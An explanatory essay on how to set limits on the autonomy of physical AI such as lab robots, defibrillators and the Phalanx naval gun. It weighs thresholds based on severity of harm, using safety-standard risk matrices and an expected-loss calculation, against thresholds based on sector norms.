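# Limits on the Autonomy of Physical AI: By Severity of Harm or by Sector Norms

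## What an autonomy threshold is

An autonomy threshold is the highest level of autonomy a machine may have for a given function before a person must approve or supervise what it does. The idea matters most for computer-controlled machines that act on the physical world, because their mistakes can injure and kill. Such machines work in laboratories, in hospitals, on roads and in the armed forces. Two obvious bases for setting the threshold are the harm the machine could do and the rules and customs of the field that uses it.

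A laboratory robot, an implanted cardioverter-defibrillator and a ship's gun can each kill a person. The robot, which mixes reagents overnight, may carry out every step on a list that a chemist approved beforehand. The defibrillator, used in patients at risk of cardiac arrest, may monitor the heart, detect a dangerous rhythm and treat it with an electric shock, as *A Contemporary Review of Subcutaneous and Extravascular Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* describes, and nobody has to approve the shock first. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles, may search for a target, evaluate it, track it, fire on it and assess the kill by itself, according to the U.S. Navy fact sheet *MK 15* (2021).

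The robot could combine two reagents that give off a poisonous gas, and the first person to arrive in the morning would breathe it. The defibrillator could itself set off a lethal heart rhythm. This is rare and usually results from bad programming or a malfunction, but *Ventricular fibrillation induced by atrial threshold search*, a case report, describes a patient in whom an automatic self-check caused it. In October 1989, during an exercise off the coast of Virginia, the Phalanx gun aboard the USS El Paso fired a second time at a target drone that was already falling, and its rounds struck the bridge of the USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer.

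A life is at stake in all three cases, but the permissions differ. The chemist has fixed every step beforehand. The defibrillator can deliver a shock at any time, unsupervised. The gun can open fire without a sailor choosing the moment, but a sailor is there to stop it. What should determine how much each machine may do alone? The need for speed explains part of the difference, since a patient in cardiac arrest cannot wait for a doctor to approve the shock. But urgency is only a reason to want a machine to act alone, and allowing it to do so requires a further argument.

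### The terms of the question

Physical AI is any AI system whose outputs move or release something in the physical world, such as a robot arm, an infusion pump or a munition. The nearest established term is "embodied AI", which *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) applies to systems that are grounded in the physical world and learn through perception and action. The paper contrasts these with chatbots, which have no body, and with classical industrial robots, which have a body but little autonomy or capacity to reason. Physical AI is a broader category because it doesn't require learning, so it also includes defibrillators and guns.

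A gun first installed in 1980 may hardly count as AI, but the label matters little here. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, distinguishes a machine's complexity from its relationship to a human controller. Even a simple machine can operate without human control. A land mine works by a mechanical switch, and once someone has armed it, no person takes any part in what happens next.

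A machine's autonomy level for a specific function is how much of the sensing, deciding and acting it does without a person. The autonomy threshold is the highest level that the people in charge permit for that function under stated conditions.

Those are the machine's operating conditions: the place, time, targets or materials, and users for which someone has tested its autonomy and allowed it. Defibrillators are an example. *Clinical performance of subcutaneous vs. transvenous implantable defibrillator* describes how clinicians followed medical guidelines in setting the heart rates at which a device would act. For patients who had a device as a precaution and had not yet had a dangerous rhythm, they usually switched on a single detection window, which required 30 intervals between beats at a rate of 250 a minute. For patients who had already survived such a rhythm, they added a second window,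 at 187 beats a minute or a little below the rate of the patient's known arrhythmia. The device can do the same things in both groups, but the doctors have changed when it may do them. *Tachycardia detection in ICDs by Boston Scientific* (Zanker, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) likewise treats programming as fitting the device to the individual patient, and warns that it may affect how patients fare. The Phalanx has comparable settings. It ignores anything moving away from the ship, and its operators can adjust the minimum and maximum speeds of the objects it will engage.

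A machine that behaves well within its operating conditions may behave badly outside them. Perlo and colleagues point to the "reality gap", meaning that it remains hard to get a model trained only in simulation to act as intended in the real world. Permission for a robot to handle certain chemicals in one laboratory is therefore weak evidence that it should be allowed to handle others elsewhere.

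Severity is how bad a harm is if it happens, including how many people it kills or injures, whether the damage can be undone, and how far it spreads. Risk combines severity with the probability of the harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that one design of defibrillator kills a patient once in a hundred thousand shocks and another once in a hundred. The severity is the same, one death, but the second design carries a thousand times the risk per shock. A limit based on severity would therefore treat the two designs alike, unlike a limit based on risk.

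Sector norms are the laws, standards, professional duties and customs that a field such as medicine or the armed forces uses to govern its own work. One example is the set of guidelines the cardiologists followed. Another would be a navy's orders about when a gun crew may switch to automatic fire.

### Autonomy belongs to a function

Scharre and Horowitz call it meaningless to describe a machine as autonomous without naming the task, as people often do with cars and weapons. Their example is a car that drives itself from one place to another while a person still chooses the destination, and perhaps the route. Similarly, *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines automation as a device independently accomplishing a function that a human used to carry out.

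In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) introduced a widely used division of a machine's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. They wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate, and to what extent. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, so a machine's autonomy is a profile of four values, and a single grade for the whole machine leaves out most of that information.

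| Function | Reagent robot | Implanted defibrillator | Phalanx in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Measures volumes and temperatures | Picks up the heart's electrical signals | Searches for and detects objects by radar |
| Analysing it | Compares the readings with the list | Works out the rate and classifies the rhythm | Evaluates speed and course, tracks the object |
| Deciding | Very little: the chemist chose the steps | Selects pacing or a shock, within the doctor's settings | Selects whether and when to fire, within the crew's settings |
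| Acting | Dispenses and mixes | Delivers the treatment | Fires, then assesses the kill |

All three machines "run on their own", but the most important difference between them is how much each one decides. The laboratory robot carries out every step but decides almost nothing. If the chemist's list is sound and the robot follows it, every step reflects the chemist's judgement. If the robot instead chose its next experiment based on the last result, the third row of the table would change completely, while the fourth would stay the same. A rule that referred only to "autonomous laboratory robots" would not distinguish between these two cases.

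The functions also depend on one another, which complicates limiting just one of them. The same clinical study of defibrillators includes a recording of a device that delivered a shock because of electrical noise from the patient's muscles. The error was in the analysis, and it reached the patient because no person checked the analysis before the device acted. Whoever sets a threshold for acting therefore has to consider how good the sensing and analysis are. Putting a person at the last step is one remedy, and a better filter for muscle noise is another.

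In the military debate, the four functions divide further. Scharre and Horowitz list acquiring, tracking, identifying and cueing targets; aiming; selecting and prioritising targets; timing the shot; homing in; and detonating. They observe that some of these tasks matter more than others to human control. A missile that steers itself towards a target a pilot picked raises a different question from one that picks its own target. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, an article about how to define lethal autonomous weapons, urges governments to settle on function-based definitions to make such distinctions. Without shared definitions, delegates can agree on a statement about "autonomous weapons" while having different machines in mind.

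### Approval, supervision and no human role

A machine can perform any one function with human approval, under human supervision, or with no human role. With human approval, the machine waits for a person's consent before each act. Engineers and soldiers often call this having a "human in the loop". Under human supervision, or with a "human on the loop", the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With no human role, the machine acts and nobody can intervene. Scharre and Horowitz label this case "out of the loop".

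A crew can move one machine between these relations by changing a setting. The Phalanx uses the same gun, radar and ammunition whether its crew sets it to open fire automatically or to recommend fire to an operator and wait.

A patient has no say over a shock from an implanted defibrillator but can cancel one from a wearable defibrillator vest. The vest described in *Prevalence and Recovery of Arrhythmia‐Induced Cardiomyopathy* responds to a dangerous rhythm with vibration and then audible alarms, and the patient has at least 25 seconds to cancel the shock by pressing buttons. The patient therefore supervises the device, but in an unusual way, because the device delivers the shock if the patient doesn't respond, and an unconscious patient can't. The ten-step scale of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978 includes a step for this arrangement, in which the computer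 acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time.

Approval has to be for the act itself, or the term loses its use. The chemist who signs off a list in the evening has approved a plan, not each mixture as the robot makes it. If nobody is watching at three in the morning, the robot is then acting with no human role. The same is true of a defibrillator that a doctor has programmed. "No human role" therefore describes only the moment of the act, since people are always involved at some other point. Scharre (2015) argues in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* that "full autonomy" is an empty phrase because even a military system that has lost contact with its operators stays within limits that humans set, on a mission that humans chose.

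A human supervisor needs time to intervene. Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler (2014), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations*, explain that ships and bases have automatic defensive modes so that many simultaneous threats do not overwhelm them. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with supervised systems like these, for attacks that leave a human too little time to respond. But a supervisor who is too slow to engage a missile may well be too slow to stop a mistaken engagement. The supervisor can prevent a second burst of fire more reliably than the first. Two "supervised" machines can therefore leave a person with very different amounts of real control.

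### From a description to a limit

Besides the ten-step scale, there are separate autonomy scales for laboratories and for surgery, and the Pentagon sorts weapons into three classes. A system's place on any of these scales describes how it operates. The Phalanx in automatic mode performs all four functions by itself whether the ship is under attack or tied up next to a ferry terminal, but nobody would give it the same permission in both places.

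Scharre and Horowitz point out that a mine and a toaster have the same level of autonomy, since both rely on simple mechanical switches and neither involves a person once it is switched on. Their risks are radically different, but if the level alone determined what a machine may do, the same limits would have to apply to both.

A threshold adds a rule to the scale, roughly that for a given function under given operating conditions, the machine may not go above a certain level without a person. The scale only defines the levels, so the limit has to be chosen by other criteria. Parasuraman and colleagues saw that their model needed such criteria. They proposed judging a design first by its effects on the human operator (mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill) and only secondarily by matters such as the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision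 or action. That order suits an engineer who wants a person and a machine to work well together. A regulator worried about deaths could keep the same four functions and reverse the order of the criteria.

Legislators can attach a legal consequence to a level of autonomy, as British traffic law does. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the think tank Interface, discusses British statutes under which the person in charge of a car is not criminally liable for how it drives in self-driving mode. The manufacturer or software developer is responsible instead. The brief proposes a similar arrangement for AI agents, software that plans and carries out tasks for a user. On its five-level scale, liability stays largely with the user at the first two levels and falls more heavily on developers and providers at the fifth. Parliament had to enact the British rule because a car's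 ability to drive itself does not determine who is liable for a crash. It also does not determine whether the car may drive itself past a school. Liability and permission are different consequences, and lawmakers can attach either or both to the same scale.

Some specialists think the scales are poor tools even for description. Scharre and Horowitz report that different writers' levels rarely match, and that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, abandoned levels in 2012. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automated systems, doubt that frameworks of levels have much predictive value or are useful in designing highly automated systems. If they are right, a regulation that said "no higher than level 3" would have a weak basis. But a threshold doesn't need numbers. The rule "The gun may track any aircraft, but may fire on one only after an operator consents"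 specifies two functions and a human role in one of them, and a gun crew could follow it without having seen a scale.

That leaves the choice of rule. Few authors argue the question in exactly these terms, but two answers are available.

A severity-based limit depends on the worst credible harm the function could do, measured on one scale for all sectors. If the worst credible harm from the robot, the defibrillator and the gun is one death each, all three get the same limit, regardless of what chemists, cardiologists and sailors are used to.

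A sector-based limit follows from the norms of the field that deploys the machine. A laboratory, a hospital and a navy may therefore set different limits for machines that can each kill one person, without any of them being wrong.

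## The case for limits set by severity of harm

A severity-based limit has moral appeal because it treats equal harms equally. The family of a technician killed by gas that a laboratory robot released has lost as much as the family of an officer whom a naval gun killed by mistake. If human approval is meant to prevent deaths, the requirement should apparently depend on how many deaths it might prevent, not on whether the machine belongs to a university or a navy.

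Few writers argue for setting limits on physical machines by severity of harm, but most parts of the argument appear in recent work on software agents. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about AI models that write, defend and test software, comes closest. It lists five properties of an action that determine how far anyone may automate it, and the kind of organisation that runs the software is not among them. The properties are how bad the harm would be, whether someone can undo it, how the time available compares with the time a reviewer needs, whether the result can be checked independently, and whether an adversary can shape the inputs.

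Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority gives similar advice to companies in every industry. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a system's authority to act should not grow automatically as it becomes more capable, and that consequential decisions may need authorisation from a person or an institution no matter how well the system reasons.

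All three works weigh other factors alongside severity, and IMDA even includes a field's tolerance for error. So none of them proposes that severity alone should set the threshold.

### One scale for every field

A common scale would make it easier to notice when two fields treat the same harm very differently. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that regulators can express quite different dangers in one unit, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage, and so spend effort on safety consistently. (A risk threshold, in their sense, is a limit on the probability and severity of harm taken together.)

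Regulators in different industries accept very different levels of risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of the annual probability that regulators accept for an accident killing 1,000 people, which ranged from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, depending on the industry and country. Some of that variation may be justified, since some industries bring larger benefits and some dangers cost more to reduce, but a factor of 100,000 is hard to explain this way. For an individual's risk of death, many regulators use the same figure, one in a million per year, perhaps because they copied it from one another. So agreement across industries is possible, at least for that kind of risk.

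A common scale would also settle cases that fall between fields. For example, a robot in a university laboratory might prepare injections for patients at the hospital next door. Chemists might consider it a laboratory machine and doctors might consider it a medical one, and each group might expect the other to set the limit. A severity-based limit would depend on how badly the robot could harm patients, so it would be the same under either classification.

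People who want to use a machine have a reason to find its dangers acceptable. Koessler and colleagues worry about this in AI companies, which have strong incentives to argue after the fact that an estimated risk is tolerable. They suggest that a threshold fixed in advance would make this harder, but it would also give a company a reason to produce low estimates. Here a limit on severity has some advantage over a limit on risk. A manufacturer can lower its estimate of a probability from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 without anyone being able to prove it wrong, whereas a pharmacist could more easily catch a false claim that a lethal dose is safe.

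Severity scales have gaps too. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applied a set of criteria for escalating AI incidents to ten cases, some real and some constructed. Two cases, one involving sexual deepfakes and the other psychological harm to chatbot users, scored 3 on a five-point severity scale in several categories but never reached 4, although regulators had plainly treated both as severe. The scale had no way to combine scores across categories. Small harms to many people caused a similar problem until the researchers grouped incidents with a common cause.

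A limit set by the worst harm from one act could miss harm from a physical machine in the same way. If an infusion pump gives each of 50,000 patients slightly too little painkiller, no single dose comes near the limit. Gomez and colleagues propose assessing related incidents together, which would work here too, but the regulator would have to decide in advance which incidents count as related.

### Harm that nobody can undo

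Reversibility matters because it determines whether people can correct a machine after it has acted. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats it as the most important of the five properties because "reversibility converts an error into a cost". *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) argues that defences for robots run by language models have to work before harm happens, because physical harm can be permanent.

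IMDA describes how Dayos, a company that automates business software, built its limits partly on this idea. Dayos scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Password resets and similar requests, 60% of the total, went to an AI agent with no engineer involved, and a reviewer audited a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent could propose a fix but needed an engineer's approval to carry it out. The agent was not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which included security changes. The audit is enough for the first group because someone can still correct a wrongly reset password two weeks later, but it would be useless for a fatal injection.

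Advocates of severity-based limits can also argue that irreversible harm leaves no chance to learn, but this applies in full only when the first failure is so large, or spreads so far, that it destroys what people would need in order to recover. Gomez and colleagues separate several questions that are often combined under the word "irreversible": whether people can contain the harm, regain control, restore the technical system and restore society to its earlier state. A death from a faulty pump is permanent, but the hospital can contain the fault, and the manufacturer can investigate and repair every other pump of the same model, which protects other patients. Engineers have improved many machines after fatal failures in this way. If a pathogen escapes from an automated laboratory, people may have no such chance to contain the harm and learn from it.

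### How safety standards grade severity

Engineers have graded physical harm on common scales for decades. The best-known example is IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard for automatic protection systems, such as a device that closes a valve when tank pressure gets too high. It applies to all industries. The first edition appeared between 1998 and 2000 and the second in 2010. Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-1 ED3* lists a third edition in development, with voting to close on 13 November 2026.

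The standard's guidance includes a risk matrix, a grid that combines the probability of an accident with its severity. Its frequencies are measured in failures per year.

| Frequency | Catastrophic (several deaths) | Critical (one death) | Marginal (major injuries) | Negligible (minor injuries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (above 10⁻³) | I | I | I | II |
| Probable (10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴) | I | I | II | III |
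| Occasional (10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵) | I | II | III | III |
| Remote (10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶) | II | III | III | IV |
| Improbable (10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷) | III | III | IV | IV |
| Incredible (below 10⁻⁷) | IV | IV | IV | IV |

A class I risk is unacceptable in any circumstances. A class II risk is tolerable only if reducing it is impracticable or the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A class III risk is tolerable if reducing it would cost more than the benefit is worth. A class IV risk is acceptable, though it may need monitoring. A hazard that kills one person can fall into any of the four classes, depending on how often it occurs.

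Engineers estimate the risk without the protection system and compare it with the risk they can tolerate. The difference is how much the system must reduce the risk, which they express as one of four safety integrity levels, or SILs. The level limits the probability that a rarely used function fails when needed, or the rate of dangerous failures per hour if the function operates often or continuously.

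| Level | Probability of failure when needed (rare use) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A function that runs continuously should have a dangerous failure less than once in about 1,140 years at SIL 3, and less than once in about 11 years at SIL 1.

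Carmakers use an adaptation called ISO 26262. They grade each hazard by severity, by exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous) and by controllability (whether the driver or others could still avoid the harm). Each hazard then gets a level from A to D, with D the most demanding, or "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough. These are the results for the highest severity class, life-threatening or fatal injuries.

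| Exposure | Simple to control | Normally controllable | Difficult or impossible to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | QM | QM | A |
| Low | QM | A | B |
| Medium | A | B | C |
| High | B | C | D |

Severity is the same in all twelve cells, yet the requirements range from nothing special to the strictest in the standard. Controllability depends on the driver, and the level is lower if the driver can easily correct a fault. A car without a driver will usually belong in the right-hand column. Its reliability requirement is then stricter, but that doesn't settle whether the car may drive without anyone's approval.

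The same is true of the integrity levels. The ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work on safety at work, defines them by a "target failure measure", a measure of reliability. An airbag, for example, could kill the driver if it inflated at the wrong moment, so its makers have to meet demanding reliability standards, but nobody thinks the driver should have to approve each inflation.

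An argument for human approval based on these standards therefore needs another premise. Severe harm is a reason to require that the harm be unlikely. It is a reason to require human approval only if the machine can't make the harm unlikely enough alone and a person's check would lower the probability enough to justify the trouble. Koessler and colleagues point out that, in the simplest version of a risk threshold, a company may use any safety measure it likes as long as the risk stays below the threshold. A second sensor or a smaller reservoir might reduce the risk as much as a person's check would.

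Engineers already estimate how often a human operator will fail. According to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, an operator who has to act is part of the safety system, and designers typically assume that the operator will fail one time in ten in a well-designed system. That falls just short of SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level. *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, an article for control engineers, lists the conditions for counting an operator as a separate layer of protection. The operator must not have caused the problem, must have enough time to correct it, must have a clear alarm, written steps and training, and must have shown the ability to make the correction reliably. Someone who spends hours approving actions on a screen may meet none of these conditions.

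### When approval is worth its cost

The missing premise is easier to examine as a calculation. Let *p₁* be the probability that a machine makes a harmful error if it acts alone, and *p₀* the probability if a person must approve the act first. Let *S* be the loss in dollars if the harm occurs, *c* the cost of the check, mostly the reviewer's time, and *d* the probability that waiting for approval itself causes the loss, for example because the patient dies before the doctor answers.

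If the machine acts alone, the expected loss is *p₁* × *S*. With approval, the expected loss is (*p₀* + *d*) × *S*, and someone also has to pay *c*. (Adding *p₀* and *d* is accurate enough when both are small.) Approval is worth having when the first amount is greater than the second, that is, when

(*p₁* − *p₀* − *d*) × *S* > *c*.

In an invented example, a machine makes a harmful error once in 10,000 acts, so *p₁* is 0.0001. A reviewer catches four of every five errors, so *p₀* is 0.00002. The check costs $2, and waiting does no harm. The difference, *p₁* − *p₀*, is 0.00008, and dividing $2 by it gives $25,000. Approval is worth its cost only when the possible loss is larger than that.

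So far this supports a severity-based limit, because a review is worth doing to prevent a death but not a broken flask. If a regulator valued a death at an illustrative 10 million dollars, each check would cost two dollars and prevent 800 dollars of expected loss. Even a much slower and more expensive review would be worthwhile.

If waiting is dangerous enough that *d* is 0.0001, the bracket becomes −0.00002, and the left side of the inequality cannot exceed two dollars however large the loss. A larger loss makes checking less worthwhile. With 10 million dollars at stake, each check adds 200 dollars of expected loss on top of its cost. Greater severity is therefore a reason against asking for approval when delay is more dangerous than the errors a reviewer would catch.

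The other quantities move the threshold too. In each row below, the check costs two dollars.

| Situation | *p₁* | *p₀* | *d* | Approval pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0 | $25,000 |
| Inattentive reviewer | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 0 | $200,000 |
| Machine 100 times as reliable | 0.000001 | 0.0000002 | 0 | $2.5 million |
| Some danger in waiting | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0.00005 | about $67,000 |
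| More danger in waiting | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 | never |

A rule based on severity alone sets one threshold for all five rows, and that threshold can be right for at most one of them. Koessler and colleagues similarly criticize AI companies that concentrate on whether a model *could* cause large-scale harm. They warn that ignoring likelihood can make limits too restrictive, because other things may prevent the harm.

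The rule works better for lethal machines than the table suggests. With 10 million dollars at stake and a check that costs two dollars, approval is worthwhile if it reduces the probability of death by more than two in ten million. Differences in reliability between machines will often not matter, because the saving is large in either case. The result then depends on whether the bracket is positive. A severity-based limit for lethal harm is therefore a fair approximation when a person has time to think, but it is dangerous when nobody does, so it needs at least an exception for urgency.

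*Builder, Defender, Breaker* contains such an exception, for actions that must be taken faster than a competent person can review them. No one can approve each of these actions, so the choice is between letting the system act without approval and not automating the action at all. The inequality compares only two ways of using the machine and leaves out the option of not using it. If the machine kills people too often when it acts alone, and waiting for a review also kills people, it may be best to leave the machine switched off.

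A better reply from defenders of a severity-based limit is that people usually know *S* far more accurately than *p₁*. Suppose engineers can say only that a new robot's error rate lies somewhere between one in a hundred and one in a million. If a reviewer would catch four errors in five, the threshold could be anywhere from 250 dollars to 2.5 million, a range too wide to be much use. But the engineers may still know that one of the robot's tasks could kill someone and that another could only spoil a sample. Koessler and colleagues think that estimates of the risks from advanced AI have roughly this problem. There are few past incidents to learn from, so the estimates rest largely on models and expert judgement.

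Severity is also a sensible basis for deciding which requests a person should review. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns of "approval fatigue", in which users who see too many requests click "approve" by reflex. In terms of the inequality, each unnecessary request raises *p₀* towards *p₁* for all the others. The paper proposes sorting actions by reversibility and by how much damage a mistake would do, then blocking some, allowing low-risk ones automatically and sending the rest to a person. A technician who can properly review only twenty requests a day should see the twenty that could do the most harm.

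### Finding the worst credible harm

Setting limits by severity assumes that someone can identify the worst harm a machine could do. An engineer can go through the steps of a conventional robot that follows a written list. A learned system may combine steps in ways that nobody wrote down or tested. Koessler and colleagues list poor understanding of why AI systems fail, and "unknown unknowns", among the reasons that risk estimates are unreliable. These problems affect estimates of severity too.

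One answer is to have the hardware limit the harm, whatever the software does. If an infusion pump's reservoir holds less than a lethal dose, the pump can't give one from a single filling. IMDA reports a financial version from Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company whose AI agent runs the monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the total bank transfer. Secure hardware then blocks any action outside the agreed limits, so an error in the agent's reasoning can't empty the account.

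Limiting what a machine has access to works best when its job is narrow. A household robot that can use a knife and a stove, by contrast, can do a great deal of harm, and an engineer can't remove the danger without removing most of the robot's usefulness. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that limits on access have to cover indirect routes, since people and other software can act on a system's output even when the system can't act directly. For example, a laboratory robot with only harmless chemicals might still contribute to harm if a technician takes what it makes into a room with more dangerous ones. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* argues that fixed safety envelopes can also deprive a robot of the failures it needs to learn from. That seems acceptable where the failures would kill people, but hard to justify where they would only break dishes.

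A second difficulty is that people can imagine a catastrophic worst case for almost any machine, even a coffee machine. A laboratory robot, for example, could spill a solvent that catches fire, and the fire could spread to the hospital next door and kill forty patients. If limits are set by these imagined worst cases, everything requires approval, and reviewers soon stop reading the requests.

The usual reply is that only credible harms count, and "credible" most naturally means "not too improbable". Regulators in other industries have put numbers on similar judgements. In Koessler and colleagues' examples, the British nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public broadly acceptable below one in a million per plant per year and unacceptable above one in 10,000. Under American aviation guidance, the probability of failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing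 should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A regulator of physical AI could likewise ignore any scenario below a stated probability and set the limit by the worst one left. This brings probability back into the severity-based limit, but only in a modest role, since the regulator needs to know only whether each scenario is above or below the threshold.

Even this modest role leaves room for manipulation. Suppose the threshold is one in a million per year, and a manufacturer divides "the robot starts a fire" into twenty kinds of fire, each with a probability of one in two million. Each kind falls below the threshold, although together they amount to one in 100,000. The American rules for rocket launches used to set separate thresholds of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced them with a single threshold of 100 in a million for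 all three combined. Koessler and colleagues cite the change because it simplified licensing, but a combined threshold also removes the incentive to divide one risk into several smaller ones.

The regulator must also decide which consequences to count. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a threshold could cover only direct harms, and that it should specify the time period and area it covers. The American nuclear rules consider individuals within one mile of a plant and the wider population within 50 miles. A similar rule for the laboratory robot might count a fire in the building but exclude the economic effects on the town. Any such boundary is somewhat arbitrary, but a published one at least applies equally to a machine's critics and its makers.

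### Ranking harms in bands

The remaining objection is that a risk matrix can give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks, as the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). When the more severe hazards are less frequent, as they often are, the ratings can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

This problem can arise with the matrix in IEC 61508. A hazard that kills two people with a probability of 1.1 in 100,000 per year is "occasional" and "catastrophic", which puts it in class I, unacceptable in any circumstances. A hazard that kills 1,000 people with a probability of 0.9 in 100,000 per year is "remote" and "catastrophic", which puts it in class II, sometimes tolerable, even though the expected number of deaths is about 400 times as high. This happens because the two probabilities fall just either side of a frequency boundary, and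 the top severity band does not distinguish between two deaths and 1,000.

A limit based only on severity avoids the errors that come from combining severity bands with frequency bands, but it ignores frequency and still groups very different harms in the top band. Someone who requires the same approval for every "catastrophic" act will treat a forklift that could crush two workers like a chemical plant that could poison a town. More bands would help. Koessler and colleagues also describe a graph without bands, which plots the number of deaths against how often accidents with at least that many deaths occur. A regulator can draw a line across the graph and require action above it. However, the graph needs numerical estimates, and people often use a matrix because they have none.

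### What the work on AI thresholds recommends

Koessler and colleagues think risk is in principle the right basis for decisions, but that risk estimates are too unreliable in practice. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set *capability thresholds*, which are limits on what a model can do, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Testing whether a model can give useful instructions for making a weapon is easier than estimating how many people will die if it can.

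Their subject is the most advanced general-purpose models, but the method also applies to physical machines. A hospital regulator could decide what risk of death from an infusion pump is tolerable, work out which drugs and flow rates might exceed it, and require a nurse's approval for those. The nurse would apply a simple rule about drugs and doses, based on a judgement about probability that the regulator could revise as the evidence improved. This would look much like a severity-based limit to the nurse, but the regulator could loosen it for a pump with a better record.

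In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), specialists generally agreed that different thresholds should use different measures, among them the probability and severity of harm, the setting in which people use the system and its level of autonomy. The researchers invited 379 specialists to respond to 98 statements in the autumn of 2024, and 166 took part. Participants also agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking and that companies may understate their risks, but they did not agree on how to justify any particular threshold. Schuett and colleagues caution that asking so much about thresholds may have suggested to participants that thresholds are desirable.

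Lawmakers have sometimes set numerical thresholds for harm very high. Gomez and colleagues point to SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, which includes thresholds of death or serious injury to more than 50 people and more than a billion dollars in property damage. These figures are easy to apply and may suit a law about catastrophes. But they would do almost nothing to limit the autonomy of physical machines, because a robot, a defibrillator or a ship's gun that killed one person would fall far below them.

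## The case for limits set by sector norms

Where AI laws set no limit on a dangerous machine, other rules already apply. Hospitals, universities and navies had procedures for deciding who may do dangerous things long before they had robots. The case for sector-based limits is that these procedures should govern machines too, because people in a field know how things go wrong there and can enforce limits. How the people at risk relate to the danger also differs between fields.

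### What a sector knows and can enforce

A hospital might require a nurse to confirm every dose change an infusion pump proposes. Anyone can see that an overdose could kill, but the ward's staff also know how many alarms sound in an hour, how often nurses silence them without looking, which two drugs have names that people confuse, and how long it takes to reach a bed at three in the morning. In the inequality for when approval is worthwhile, a severity scale supplies only *S*, the severity of the harm, while the staff also know something about *p₀*, the probability that an error gets past the reviewer, and *d*, the danger of waiting.

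The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy institute, thinks this kind of knowledge should shape AI regulation in general. Its *Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases*, written with the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, recommends governing AI sector by sector, through existing regulators, because the risks of AI depend closely on context. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), three lawyers at the British firm Brabners, worry in *AI & Human Rights* that a single AI regulator for every industry could lack the specialist knowledge to see how differently health care and legal services use the technology.

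Limits also need enforcement, and sectors have many ways to provide it. A doctor who lets a machine exceed its permitted autonomy can lose her licence. A research ethics committee can act before anyone is hurt, such as by requiring a surgeon to stand by during a robot's first twenty operations. A ship's captain can order the gun crew back to manual fire immediately, and a sailor who disobeys may face a court martial. Incident reports work more slowly, but they let a regulator tighten a threshold after several near misses or relax it after a few years without incidents. If these measures fail, a court can order the hospital or manufacturer to pay damages. Someone who publishes a severity scale has none of these powers unless a legislature grants them.

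This is a good argument about who should set and enforce the limit, but it doesn't yet show what the limit should depend on. A hospital regulator could use all its knowledge and powers to apply the same severity scale as everyone else. To justify different limits for equal harms, the defender of sector norms has to explain why those harms might matter differently.

### Who bears the harm

A machine that kills a patient, a laboratory technician or a civilian by mistake causes equally severe harm in each case, but their families would have different grounds for complaint. A patient who accepts a defibrillator has agreed to the danger and gets the benefit. A technician never agreed to breathe poison, but she is trained and paid for the work and can refuse an unsafe task. A civilian who lives near a military target has not agreed to any of the danger.

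Those differences can justify different thresholds. The cardiologist can explain beforehand that the defibrillator will deliver shocks without anyone's approval, and the patient can refuse it. If the patient agrees, that consent partly replaces approval of each shock. Nobody can ask the civilian for her consent beforehand. An officer's approval doesn't replace it, but it at least gives one person the duty to consider her interests and answer for the result.

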